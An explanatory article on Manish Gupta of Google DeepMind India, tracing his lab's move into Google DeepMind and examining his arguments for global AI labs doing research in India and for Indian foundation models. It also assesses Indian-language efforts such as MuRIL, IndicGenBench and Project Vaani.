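# Manish Gupta on how global AI labs should serve India and the Global South

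## Who is Manish Gupta, and how did Google's India lab come under Google DeepMind?

Manish Gupta (born 1965) is a computer scientist in Bengaluru and a Senior Director at Google DeepMind, the division of Google that builds its main AI models. According to his official Google Research biography, *Manish Gupta*, he leads research teams in India and Japan. Since 2010 he has mostly run the Indian research centres of foreign companies, first IBM's, then Xerox's, then Google's. In talks and interviews he argues that the global AI labs should do research in India as well as sell there, make their models work in Indian languages, and make them cheap to run. He often speaks of India together with the rest of the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania.

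Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, and Google's Gemini series competes to be among them. Gemini is proprietary. Google also publishes the Gemma family, which Google (2024) describes as built from the same research and technology. Gemma is open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. An outside developer in India can inspect and retrain Gemma, but only people inside Google can do that with Gemini, so it matters where in Google an Indian lab sits.

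### A career in multinational labs

Gupta earned his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi in 1987 and his doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1992, according to Xerox (2013). From 2001 to 2006, he led the team at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in New York State that wrote the system software for the Blue Gene/L supercomputer.

Most designers at the time built supercomputers from the most powerful processors they could get. IBM's chief architect, Alan Gara, instead used far more processors that were weaker and drew little power. This shifted much of the difficulty to the software, because a single application had to run across 128,000 processors, while applications on existing machines usually ran into trouble beyond about 2,000. Gupta told ACM (2021), the Association for Computing Machinery, that many experts expected the project to fail, or to work only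 for a narrow class of custom-written programs. He said the finished machine needed about a hundredth of the power and floor space of the Earth Simulator, which it replaced as the fastest in the world. President Obama gave IBM the National Medal of Technology and Innovation for Blue Gene in 2009.

Gupta became chief technology officer of an IBM systems lab in India in 2006 and directed IBM Research India from February 2010 to September 2012. After some months at Goldman Sachs, he ran the Xerox Research Centre India from June 2013 to 2016. He then co-founded VideoKen, a video technology startup, and was its chief executive until August 2019. Google hired him in September 2019. These dates come from *Dr. Manish Gupta*, a profile he supplied to the Indian National Academy of Engineering.

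Gupta has run research in India for three foreign companies, which bears on his argument because he knows from the inside what a head office wants from such a lab. In 2013 Xerox said openly that it wanted its centre to "capture innovation opportunities for Xerox in emerging markets" and to strengthen its position in document and business services. Rajat Jain, who ran Xerox India, looked forward to "rapid commercialization" of the results. A lab like that has to be useful to its parent company's business, so anything it does for India must either come out of that business or have a separate justification.

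Gupta also has a stake in what he recommends. When he tells global companies to do research in India, he is recommending the kind of institution that has employed him for most of his time there. That is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong, and few people have more experience of the matter.

### The lab of 2019

Google announced its lab in Bengaluru, Google Research India, on 19 September 2019, with Gupta as its leader. In the announcement, *Google Research India*, Jay Yagnik (2019), then a vice president at Google AI, gave the lab two "pillars". The first was fundamental research in computer science and AI, done by an in-house team together with Indian universities. The second was applying that research to big problems in fields like healthcare, agriculture and education. The second pillar also had a commercial aim, which was to use the research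 to improve the apps and services that billions of people use. Milind Tambe, a Harvard professor, joined part-time as director of "AI for Social Good".

In Google Research's later description of the lab, *India research lab*, product work has become a separate goal, alongside scientific and societal impact. The page lists eight teams. One worked on advertising for the "next billion users", people only now coming online. Others covered health, satellite imagery, computer vision, language, models of human cognition, and the theory of machine learning. Tambe's team worked with social organisations on public health, conservation and agriculture. The page mentions education only in connection with the social-good work, which is less than Yagnik's announcement might suggest.

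The health research illustrates what the second pillar meant in practice. Google Research lists a 2022 paper on PACE among Gupta's publications. PACE is an automated fitness coach that uses rules from a behavioural-science model to choose which encouraging text to send. For 21 days, 18 people had an ordinary human coach, while another 15 had a human coach who worked from PACE's framework. The PACE group was active on 85% of days and the other group on 92%, and their step counts were nearly the same (6,674 and 6,605). The researchers found no significant difference, but with groups that small, only a large difference would have been significant. The result is therefore little more than encouraging for places short of coaches.

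### How the lab changed hands

Until 2023 Google had two big AI groups. Google Brain was part of Google Research, the company's general research division, and DeepMind was a separate lab founded in 2010. On 20 April 2023 the two merged as Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Demis Hassabis (2023) told staff that the work needed to move faster, with simpler decision-making, and that the merger would combine the company's AI talent and computing power.

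At least part of the Indian lab did not join at that point. In October 2023 its language lead, Partha Talukdar, still referred to "my group at Google Research India" in an interview with ACM (2023).

In April 2024, Sundar Pichai told employees in a note, *Building for our AI future*, that the teams in Google Research that focused on building models would move into Google DeepMind. The aim was to put "compute-intensive model building in one place" and give Google's product groups a single point of access to the models. Teams working on responsible AI moved too. Google Research kept computing systems, including quantum computing; foundational machine learning and algorithms; and "applied science and society".

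Pichai's note did not mention India, and read literally, it could have split Gupta's lab in two. One of the lab's two pillars, research on language models and efficient model designs, looks like model building, while the other, health and agriculture, looks like applied science and society, which was not part of the move.

Gupta's title changed around this time. In February 2024, conference organisers listed him as Director of Google Research for a talk about AI in India and the Global South (Gupta, *The Transformative Power of AI and Open Challenges*). By July, Business Standard was interviewing him as one of two senior executives of Google DeepMind (Abrar, *India uniquely positioned to drive new AI innovations*). On 17 July, two Google managers wrote of "the Google DeepMind India team" (Banks and Padmanabhan, 2024, *The I/O journey continues in Bengaluru*). In November 2024, at a Google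 event for startups, Gupta said "our own lab, our Google DeepMind in India", according to Businessworld's *India poised for AI leadership but needs greater research investment*. That seems to be the closest he has come to describing the change publicly.

The lab, or most of it, seems to have moved by mid-July as a result of Pichai's April note. This is an inference from titles and dates, since there appears to be no announcement that the whole lab moved. Stackforce's *Manish Gupta*, a profile on a recruiting site, fits badly with this account. It lists Gupta's Google Research post as ending in May 2024 and his Google DeepMind post as starting in November, which would leave him without a job at Google in the month Abrar met him as a Google DeepMind executive. November may be the date of a new title, and a recruiter's profile isn't strong evidence either way.

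For individual teams the evidence is better:

- **Language.** Ashutosh Sathe, a research engineer, describes a Languages team at Google DeepMind India under Talukdar, the same person who led the group at Google Research India.
- **Machine learning and optimization.** A job advert, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist*, places this team "at Google DeepMind India". The team works on making large models efficient.
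- **Social good.** Tambe's current biography, Google Research's *Milind Tambe*, gives his post as director of AI for Social Good at Google DeepMind.
- **Agriculture.** In July 2024 Google credited Google DeepMind and a second Google team in India with work on flood forecasting and healthcare, and presented its mapping of Indian farm fields as part of the same effort.

So at least some of the applied work moved as well, and the lab was not simply divided along Pichai's line. It is unclear where the advertising and cognition teams ended up. Google Research still had a page for an India Research Lab in September 2026, but the page is more likely out of date than a sign that part of the lab stayed behind, since it names Talukdar and Tambe as team leads and its featured papers stop at 2023. Divy Thakkar, who helped to set up the lab, now calls himself a founding member of "Google DeepMind India",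 although the lab did not have that name when it opened.

### What the move could change

The most likely gain from the move is access to Google's flagship models and the computing power to train them. Google had put its compute-intensive model building in one division, and a lab outside it would have found it harder to train large models or alter Gemini. The Indian researchers can now work on the flagship models directly. Google has since credited the Bengaluru teams with work on Gemini Flash and with MatFormer, a way of combining models of different sizes in one framework, though they had begun some of this research before the move.

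If the lab lost anything in the reorganisation, it was most likely some freedom to choose its own problems. Hassabis and Pichai both justified the change by focus and speed, and a division racing to build one family of models has less reason to let a distant lab follow local needs. The optimization team's stated goals reflect this pressure. At Google Research India, the team aimed to design robust algorithms that work "(almost) out of the box". The later advert calls for "ultra-efficient, adaptable, and performant large models for everyone", mentions "critical product launches in Google", and gives artificial general intelligence as the end goal. It does not mention health, agriculture or education. Still, this was always the lab's most theoretical team, and researchers across the field turned to large models in the same years, so some of the shift would probably have happened anyway.

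Local projects continued after the move. In July 2025, more than a year later, Gupta announced that Google would work with BharatGen, a group at IIT Bombay, on speech and language models for Indian languages (The Week's *Google to collaborate with IIT Bombay’s BharatGen* (2025)). Neither Gupta nor Google seems to have said publicly whether the Bengaluru lab sets its own programme or proposes one to managers in London and California who weigh it against the needs of Gemini.

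In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini chatbot also joined Google DeepMind, according to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*, which made the division responsible for a mass-market product as well as research. In early August 2026, Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, as Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported. In their messages to staff, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app. They also announced that Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, was leaving to start a new company.

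The messages don't mention India or Gupta. According to the headline of Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* (2026), Pichai was shifting the "centre of gravity back to California". If that is right, it would hardly help a lab in Bengaluru set its own agenda, though nothing specific has come out. Gupta appears to hold the same post. Ashoka University's *Manish Gupta*, a page for its advisers, still listed him as Senior Director at Google DeepMind in July 2026, shortly before the reshuffle, and there seem to have been no reports of a new job since.

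### The sources for his views

Gupta seems not to have written a policy paper or long essay on what global labs should do for India. His views have to be gathered from short interviews, conference talks and reports of Google events, and some of the newspaper coverage comes straight from press releases. The 2021 ACM interview gives his answers at length, but it took place well before the lab came under Google DeepMind. Much of the later material is brief and promotional. A wire report in The Week, *AI most powerful force for progress boosts scientific discovery capabilities* (2025), says he called AI humanity's most powerful force for progress. Karishma Asoodani's *Inside Google DeepMind’s Mission Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) attributes to him the claim that over 70% of Gemini users report renewed confidence in communication and problem-solving, but cites no survey.

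Reporters also get details wrong. In November 2024, Businessworld reported Gupta talking about "zero-purpose" languages, but his term is "zero-corpus", meaning languages with no online text, audio or transcripts from which a model could learn. Sources also differ on his area of responsibility. Google's biography lists India and Japan, while the wire report on BharatGen lists India and the Asia-Pacific region. Gupta speaks as a Google employee, often at the company's own events, and it can be hard to tell his personal convictions from Google's position.

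Google's Manish Gupta is also easy to confuse with another Manish Gupta who works on machine learning and language, a principal applied researcher at Microsoft in Hyderabad. The Microsoft researcher spent the summer of 2010 at IBM's Watson center, where Google's Gupta had worked for over a decade. He has a post at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, and Google's Gupta has held a chair at the institute of the same name in Bangalore.

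## What does Gupta want global labs to do in India besides selling their products?

Gupta wants foreign AI companies to do local research in India that produces new methods, data or models, not just deploy existing models or products to Indian users. He seldom asks the companies for this directly. In most of the talks where he raises it, he urges Indian founders and business leaders to spend more on research themselves, and he cites his own lab as an example of what a foreign company can contribute.

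### The argument in his own words

In November 2024 Gupta told startups at a Google event in Bengaluru that India could become a leader in AI but needed to "invest more in AI research" to get there. He also advised them to work with leading researchers and build the latest results into their products, as he said his own lab and Indian universities were doing. Alongside his appeal, Businessworld cited private AI investment of $1.4 billion in India and over $67 billion in the United States.

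Gupta was blunter in 2025, when he told Ideas of India, a conference run by the broadcaster ABP Network, that "India is not a poor country anymore" and should take bold steps towards its own foundation models. According to Adgully's *India Must Take Bold Steps in Foundational AI, Says Google DeepMind Exec* (2025), he disputed the assumption that such models must cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He said ChatGPT and its rivals took off because of an invention, the transformer, the network design behind most language models. At a startup summit that year, he said India was far behind China and the US in research. According to TelecomLive's *Indian AI talent and founders need to ‘wake up’* (2025), he wanted India's private industry to "wake up" and fund research so that Indians could be "makers of these technologies, not just consumers".

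The transformer shows how much one idea can be worth, but Google researchers invented it inside one of the world's richest companies, and turning it into ChatGPT took a great deal of money and computing power. The example therefore supports paying for research more than the claim that India can build foundation models on a small budget.

At DevSparks, a 2025 conference for developers, Gupta came closest to explaining why a foreign company should pay for research in India. He credited teams in Bengaluru with much of Gemini Flash, the faster and cheaper version of Google's main model, and spoke of solutions for India that also serve the world. His reasoning seems to be that India has many users and tight budgets, so a method that works there will be useful almost anywhere, and the company will get its money back. Google also credits the Bengaluru teams, but it doesn't appear to have published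 who did what, so the size of their contribution is hard to check.

### What India gets from a lab, and what still leaves

The best-supported benefit is skills. In *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (2026), Amitendu Palit and Kanika Kaur of the National University of Singapore write that India has plenty of developers but too few top researchers. They say this is because many of the best students take a first degree in India and then leave for the US or Europe, partly because few Indian research institutions can compete. India spends about 0.6% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.4% in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly found that Indian policy had concentrated on computing hardware and, to some extent, language models, while neglecting data, talent and research.

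A lab in Bengaluru gives some of those graduates a reason to stay, which a sales office can't do. But it might also hire people whom Indian universities and startups need. Google partly offsets this by paying for training. *Powering India's AI Progress* (2025), published by Google, reports that the company supported nearly 1,000 years of PhD-level work at more than 25 Indian institutions over five years, or around 200 students at any one time.

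Data is a second benefit, provided the lab releases it. Palit and Kaur note that global technology firms hold much of India's digital data on their own servers, and that even a well-funded Indian startup like Sarvam AI has had to rely on synthetic data (text generated by a model). Google's work with the Indian Institute of Science on Project Vaani, an open collection of Indian speech, helps reduce this imbalance. Deployment alone would probably make it worse, since each new user's data goes to the company.

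Local researchers may also gain a say in what the company works on. An engineer in Bengaluru who finds that a model fails in Marathi can try to fix it, while a salesperson can only report the problem. It is unclear how much say the Bengaluru lab has had since the 2024 reorganisation.

Google still owns what its employees invent in India, and it collects the profits from Gemini. Something similar happened with the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a public system that lets any bank or app send money to any other. India designed UPI, but Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it, as Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) point out in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Designing UPI didn't keep the payments market in Indian hands, so hosting part of a foreign company's research is unlikely to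 do that for AI.

Foreign governments can also make decisions without India's involvement. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. Shaastra, an IIT Madras magazine, describes the calls for independent Indian AI that followed. The models were available again on 1 July, but a research lab in India would not have protected the country from the order. A similar order covering Gemini could shut Google's Indian researchers out of the model they work on.

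Google has partly addressed this problem. Indian organisations can now run Gemini in data centres inside the country, cut off from the public internet, according to Google's *Deepening our commitment to India's AI ambition* (2026). This keeps their data in India. They would presumably still depend on Google for licences and new versions, and the arrangement remains a way of deploying Google's model.

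### Fifteen million dollars and fifteen billion

The grants Google announced for India in December 2025 give some idea of what it funds besides its own operations.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI centres founded by the Indian government | $8 million | Applied research on health, cities, education and farming |
| Wadhwani AI, a non-profit | $2.5 million | Piloting an assistant for health workers that runs on Gemini |
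| Wadhwani AI | $2 million | Developing and deploying a language model for agriculture |
| IIT Bombay | $2 million | Founding a research hub for Indian language technology |
| Health-model projects | $0.4 million | Building on MedGemma, Google's open medical models |
| Gnani.AI, CoRover.AI and IIT Bombay | $0.15 million | Work with Gemma, at $50,000 each |
| **Total** | **$15.05 million** | |

The wire report in The Week names BharatGen, the government-backed model project based at IIT Bombay, as the recipient of the last $50,000. Google's page names only IIT Bombay and says the money is for a database of diseases and genetic conditions relevant to Indians.

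Two months earlier, Google had announced a $15 billion AI hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh, including a gigawatt-scale data centre built with the Adani Group. The grants come to a thousandth of that amount.

The grants cover only what Google gives to other people, so we can't conclude from them that it spends a thousandth as much on Indian research as on Indian data centres. Its own lab also has to pay for salaries and computing time. Google doesn't seem to publish those costs, but they could easily be larger than the grants. To take invented but plausible numbers, 100 researchers costing $150,000 a year each would cost $15 million annually before anyone trained a model. The grants also come from a single round of announcements. In November 2026 Google promised another $5 million to IIT Kharagpur, where Sundar Pichai studied, as Hindustan Times' *Google announces $5 million funding for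 IIT Kharagpur to boost AI research* (2026) reported. Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) says the money is for advanced AI research and training scientists.

The hub is a long-lived business asset. Google can sell the hub's computing power to customers and might use some of it for research. The comparison still shows how little Google gives Indian institutions relative to what it is building for itself. This matters for Gupta's argument because Indian institutions are more likely to control the results of work they run themselves than of work done inside Google.

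### What the other companies do

Deshmukh and colleagues looked at several foreign companies' plans for India and found that they mostly involve deploying AI. OpenAI's Learning Accelerator widens teachers' access to AI. Anthropic's strategy centres on increasing AI use in farming and education and making it available in Indian languages. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped Microsoft with Meta and Amazon as companies offering cloud infrastructure, AI skills training and applications. Microsoft plans to invest $17.5 billion, including in a new cloud region in Hyderabad, according to Palit and Kaur.

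Microsoft is the closest match to Google because it also runs a research lab in Bengaluru, Microsoft Research India. That lab opened in 2005, before Google's, so Gupta's model of a foreign company doing serious research in India did not start with Google.

Much of what Google does in India is deployment as well. In February 2026 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Indian public bodies. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) describes the partnership largely as giving Indian scientists access to models such as AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of mutations in DNA, and giving schools assistants based on Gemini. Scientists may well do valuable local research with these tools, but Google's part is to supply something it has already built. A 56-hour course that Google brought to India in July 2026 is closer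 to what Gupta asks for, because it teaches students to build and fine-tune language models themselves.

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the companies' strategies position India as a place for localising existing models, "not as a locus of control or leadership". If Bengaluru researchers helped to create Gemini Flash, Google does more in India than localise models, but the criticism about control is much harder to answer.

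### Should India build its own foundation models?

Gupta's best-known opponent on this question is Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. In October 2024 Nilekani advised Indian startups to leave large language models to the "big boys" of Silicon Valley, who could spend billions on them. NDTV reported him as saying that Indians should use those models to generate synthetic data and quickly train small models of their own.

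Gupta said "I respectfully disagree" at the Bengaluru Tech Summit the next month, according to TelecomLive's *Google counters Nilekani; says it’s not LLM vs use cases*. He argued that Nilekani was "not preaching what he practised", because with Aadhaar Nilekani had started with foundations and let the uses follow. Gupta said India should do the same with AI and treat its constraints as "ingredients for innovation". Nilekani replied in Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* (2024) that if India had $50 billion, it should spend it on computing power, infrastructure and an AI cloud.

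The Aadhaar comparison is clever but limited, because nobody else was going to build an identity system for India, whereas capable foundation models already exist and anyone can download some of them. India's record of building technological foundations is also mixed. Palit and Kaur recall Semiconductor Complex Limited, a state-owned chipmaker established in 1976 that never achieved what the government had hoped. Nilekani wants to build foundations too, starting with computing power, so he and Gupta differ over which layer India most needs to own.

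Nilekani's position also has a weakness. In an August 2026 speech, reported in IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026), he said that AI infrastructure, in which he included larger models, chips and data centres, "eventually gets commoditised", and that the value would move to applications. If so, his recommendation to put $50 billion into infrastructure is odd, unless he thinks India needs its own supply whether or not it makes money.

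Gupta is right that a country can train a useful foundation model for well under hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the Wadhwani Foundation's *India’s pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)*, the Indian government gave Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch. That is about 18 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $36 million, less than a thousandth of Nilekani's $50 billion, though salaries, data and failed experiments would add to the total. These figures don't show that a country could train a frontier model so cheaply, and Gupta didn't distinguish between the two kinds of model in his remarks at Ideas of India.

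*Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, an Outlook Business column by Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya, also focuses on cost. It responds to Nilekani with a list of techniques for making models cheaper, but several of them weaken the case for India building its own. Distillation trains a small model to copy a large one, and Q-LoRA is a cheap way to adjust an already trained model. Both start from a large model, so they fit Nilekani's plan at least as well as Gupta's.

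A better reason to train models in India is that people learn how by doing it. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, made a similar point in a reply to Nilekani on X, writing that Nilekani was wrong to push Indians to ignore the skill of training models and that it was "essential to do both", as NDTV reported. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar makes a different argument, about how well models suit Indian users. He said at a summit in Delhi that what a villager in Maharashtra feels may be very different from what a Western European feels, and that the usual benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks used to compare models, miss this (Business Today (2026)). This is a strong argument for Indian data and tests, but a weaker one for training from scratch, since a developer can use both with an existing model.

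In practice Indian companies are doing both. Gupta announced in July 2025 that Sarvam, Soket AI and Gnani, which the government's IndiaAI Mission chose to help build home-grown models, were also building on Google's Gemma. A report on Magzter said this might seem contradictory, since the mission wanted models built from scratch. BharatGen, a consortium of Indian institutes, has gone further in developing independent models. According to Palit and Kaur, it has produced its own models for text, speech and scanned documents and aims to cover more than 20 Indian languages. Google is collaborating with it on speech recognition and text-to-speech.

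Gupta says India should have its own foundation models, but Google, his employer, mostly helps Indians adapt the ones it has made. A company that builds on Gemma can keep its copy and run it without anyone's permission. That gives it real independence, but it can't choose what went into the original training, and if it wants a better base model it must wait for Google or switch to another supplier. Deshmukh and colleagues ask whether such startups will be more than "barnacles on the hull" of the big technology companies. Still, a strong Indian foundation model would compete with Gemini, so Gupta's call for one goes beyond Google's obvious interest. That makes it more credible than his praise for Gemma.

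The Indian government has not taken either side. In *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, its economists reject scale for its own sake and prefer many projects tailored to particular sectors. The IndiaAI Mission spends most of its money on computing power, as Nilekani would like, but also pays startups to train foundation models. Palit and Kaur recommend a similar mixture, starting with smaller models and working up to larger ones. That seems sensible for a country with a limited research budget, and it is compatible with most of what Gupta wants.

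### What he asks of governments

Gupta thinks AI is too important to go unregulated, but he wants the rules to be balanced. In a December 2025 interview with the news agency PTI, he commended the Indian government for regulating in a way "that doesn't come in the way of innovation", according to Rediff Money's *AI Impact* (2025). He has held roughly this view for some time. He discussed the need for regulation in a June 2023 interview with Dhanrajani (2023), *In Conversation With Dr Manish Gupta, Google Research India*, and in April 2025 he pointed out the government's pro-innovation stance to Asoodani.

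Almost everyone favours balanced rules, so Gupta's position means little without specific ones, and he named none in the PTI report. The approach he praised is light. India's AI governance guidelines tell regulators to "avoid compliance-heavy regimes" and to review their rules periodically. Deshmukh and colleagues complain that this leaves much of the job to technical safeguards and unenforceable voluntary promises.

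Google would have to pay to comply with stricter rules, so a Google executive's approval of light rules is weak evidence that such rules protect the public. His support would be more informative if he backed a specific requirement that was expensive for Google, such as independent testing of Gemini in Indian languages before release.

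## How does Gupta propose to make AI work in India's languages, and how far has that got?

Only about 11% of people in India speak English, Gupta told ACM in 2021, and most of the country's other languages have little text on the web. By his count there are over 1,500 of them, 22 with official status. He wanted everyone to have access to information in their own language. His teams have since worked on this by building models that can handle how Indians actually write and by recording languages that have almost no data.

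### Why everyday writing is hard for a model

The shortage of text is only part of the problem. Many Indians mix two languages in one sentence (code mixing). They also often write Indian languages in Latin letters (transliteration), and they spell the same word in different ways.

A language model splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and relies on what it learned about those pieces in training. If it learned Hindi from text in Devanagari, the usual script, Hindi typed in Latin letters breaks into fragments it learned little about. Inconsistent spelling makes this worse. The Hindi word for "not" can appear as *nahin*, *nahi* or *nahee*, and each form may be too rare in the training data for the model to connect them. Code mixing is difficult because most training documents use only one language, so the model has few examples of Hindi grammar with English nouns.

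Google's MuRIL, a model for 16 Indian languages and English, was an early attempt to fix this. In *MuRIL*, Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues (2021) explain that existing multilingual models covered more than 100 languages, which left little room for Indian ones in the vocabulary or the training data. They trained a model on just these 17 languages. Some of the training data paired text in an Indian language with its English translation, or text in an Indian script with the same text in Latin letters. The model was given both versions with some words hidden and had to guess the missing words, which taught it to connect the two.

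They also repeated the Wikipedia text of smaller languages. The multiplier was the ratio of the largest language's text to the smaller one's, raised to the power 0.7, so a language with a hundredth as much text as the largest would have its articles repeated about 25 times. Repetition keeps the larger languages from crowding out the smaller ones, but it adds no new sentences.

Khanuja and colleagues compared MuRIL with multilingual BERT, an earlier Google model of the same design. They trained both on English examples of each task and tested them in Indian languages. MuRIL averaged 68.6 out of 100 and the older model 59.1. On Indian languages written in Latin letters, MuRIL scored 48.9 and the older model 21.1. One Hindi sentence in Latin letters meant that Ramu didn't let the film's pace slow down. The older model labelled it negative, while MuRIL correctly labelled it positive.

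The Latin-letter result probably overstates MuRIL's ability. The researchers converted the test sentences with the same software they had used on much of the training data, and people spell far less consistently than software does. MuRIL also needed public text in every language it covered, so it could not help with languages that had none.

### How far Indian languages lag behind English

MuRIL could label a text or find an answer in it, but it was not built to write replies as a chatbot does. To test how well models write, the Bengaluru lab's language team made *IndicGenBench* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in 29 languages, most of them Indian. The team hired professional translators to extend existing English tests to these languages. The tasks were translating, summarising English news articles in another language, answering questions about a passage in the same language,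 and answering questions in another language about an English passage, with the answer in either language. The team thanks Manish Gupta for his support; the Gupta in the citation is Nitish Gupta.

They tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA, BLOOM, mT5, Gemma and PaLM 2, Google's main model before Gemini. The largest PaLM 2 did best on most tasks, but still much worse than it did in English. The scores below, out of 100, measure overlap with a reference answer.

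| Task (largest PaLM 2) | English | Average for the Indic languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an English article | 41.1 | 21.2 |
| Answering questions, passage in the same language | 83.7 | 69.3 |
| Answering in English about an English passage | 71.4 | 55.9 |

GPT-4 also did worse in the Indic languages on the first two tasks, but on the third it scored higher in them (46.0) than in English (37.9). The higher score is unlikely to reflect greater ability in the Indic languages. It may come from how GPT-4 phrased its answers, since a correct but wordy answer overlaps less with a short reference answer.

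PaLM 2 could often translate from a language that it could not write well. Its score for translating into English fell only from 68.2 for the languages with the most web text to 62.6 for those with the least, while its score for translating out of English fell from 56.9 to 41.9. Native speakers who checked its output in Awadhi, Haryanvi and Chhattisgarhi found Hindi words mixed in and verbs with the wrong endings.

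All these models are now obsolete. In 2025 Gupta said Gemini was "the best model, bar none" across the roughly 29 Indian languages Google had tested, according to Outlook Business' *Gemini Being Trained to Understand Over 100 Indian Languages*. He was comparing Gemini with its rivals, so it could still be much worse in Marathi, for example, than in English.

A more recent figure comes from *India's AI ambitions hinge on closing the country's vast language divide* (2026), a Bloomberg commentary in ThePrint, which reports that GPT-5 answered only about 45% of questions correctly on a benchmark covering 11 Indian languages. The commentary doesn't name the study or give an English score, so the 45% may partly reflect hard questions. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The commentary says the gap is most persistent in speech, where regional accents, background noise and the mixing of languages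 add to the difficulty. A gap probably remains, but its current size is unclear.

### Recording languages that have no data

Better training methods can't do much for a language with no data. Morni, short for Multimodal Representation for India, is the lab's project to build models for 125 languages with over 100,000 speakers each. Gupta told a fintech conference in Mumbai that 73 of them had no digital corpus, Businessworld reported. He calls these zero-corpus languages. His figures vary between talks, and in 2025 he cited 135 languages, 72 of them zero-corpus.

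Some of this variation may arise because it is hard to decide what counts as a separate language. The 2011 census counted 121 languages by grouping mother tongues with over 10,000 speakers, treating Bhojpuri, for example, as a form of Hindi.

The main effort to collect data for Morni's languages is Project Vaani, an open speech collection that Google runs with the Indian Institute of Science and ARTPARK, a technology centre at the institute. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The project goes district by district, because the same language can sound quite different a few hundred kilometres away. In each district, local coordinators recruit at least 800 people and check identity documents to confirm that they are natives of the area. The speakers look at photographs, many of them taken in their own district, and say whatever comes to mind in the language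 they use at home. They talk for 10 to 20 seconds per picture, and for no more than 15 minutes in total. This produces about 200 hours of speech in most districts.

Pictures work better than written prompts for people who can't read and for languages with no script, and they bring out natural speech. People from the same district then transcribe 5–10% of the recordings. After automated and human checks, the project releases the data for anyone to use, including commercially, as long as they give credit.

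| Date | Hours of speech | Hours transcribed | Languages | Districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 14,500 | not given | 59 | 80 |
| July 2025 | 21,500 | 835 | 86 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 31,255 | 2,043 | 105 | 165 |
| Target announced in 2022 | 154,000 | all | not given | 773 |

The first row comes from Businessworld and included 15 languages that previously had no digital data. The second comes from Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* (2025).

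Vaani has grown quickly but has reached only about a fifth of its targets for hours and districts. The original plan was to transcribe everything, but Pulikodan and colleagues now describe transcribing a small share as a deliberate way to balance cost and scale.

Vaani also covers its 105 languages very unevenly. Hindi makes up nearly half the audio. Only 28 languages, including English, have more than 100 hours. Another 26 have less than an hour. Dogri, one of India's 22 official languages, has 21 minutes, and Kuki has about two, which is too little to train a useful speech recogniser. But Vaani has 486 hours of Chakma, 471 of Garo and 121 of Wancho. No earlier open collection of Indian speech in Pulikodan and colleagues' comparison covered more than 23 languages, so Vaani is a real advance for these smaller languages.

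The data also has relatively few speakers who are older or have little schooling, though these people might gain most from speaking to a computer instead of typing. The project wanted an even spread of ages from 20 to 70, but 61% of speakers were between 20 and 30. About a third of all speakers were graduates.

Still, Pulikodan and colleagues substantially improved three open speech recognition models by training them further on the recordings in six of the languages. For Chakma and Bhojpuri they could test only on Vaani's own recordings, because no other public test existed. They also trained separate Hindi models on speech from nine states, and each did better in nearby states than in distant ones, which supports the decision to collect by district.

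### Collecting a language and supporting it

A language can be in Vaani long before it works in a Google product. In November 2024 Google Translate supported 28 Indian languages, according to Businessworld. In 2025 Gupta said that Gemini worked in nine and that Google was training it to understand over 100, according to Outlook Business. *Google brings Indic language AI to agriculture and healthcare* (Das, 2025) reported in December that Google had embedded 29 Indian languages and dialects in Gemini.

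These numbers measure different things. "Works in nine" probably refers to the languages Google officially offers in the app, while 29 is also the number of languages in IndicGenBench and may refer to those Google tests. A Garo speaker can't tell from either number whether Gemini works well in her language, and a company can truthfully announce data in over 100 languages while offering a good product in far fewer.

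### Translation is not enough

Gupta also argues that translating English answers won't give Indians what they need. A farmer in Maharashtra with a pest on her cotton, for example, needs advice that fits the local season and soil and recommends pesticides sold nearby. Advice written for a farmer in Texas could be useless to her even in perfect Marathi. IndicGenBench is a poor test for this kind of failure because its questions are translated from English, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss things specific to India.

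The two Wadhwani AI projects that Google funds add local knowledge in different ways. The farming project trains a model called Garuda on agriculture. Garuda will power AgriVaani, an app that advises farmers on crops, livestock and pests. HealthVaani, an assistant for health workers, instead uses one Gemini model to retrieve relevant material and another to write and translate the answer, according to Google. Retrieval is easier to keep current because replacing an outdated document doesn't require retraining a model. Google's announcement includes no accuracy results for either app.

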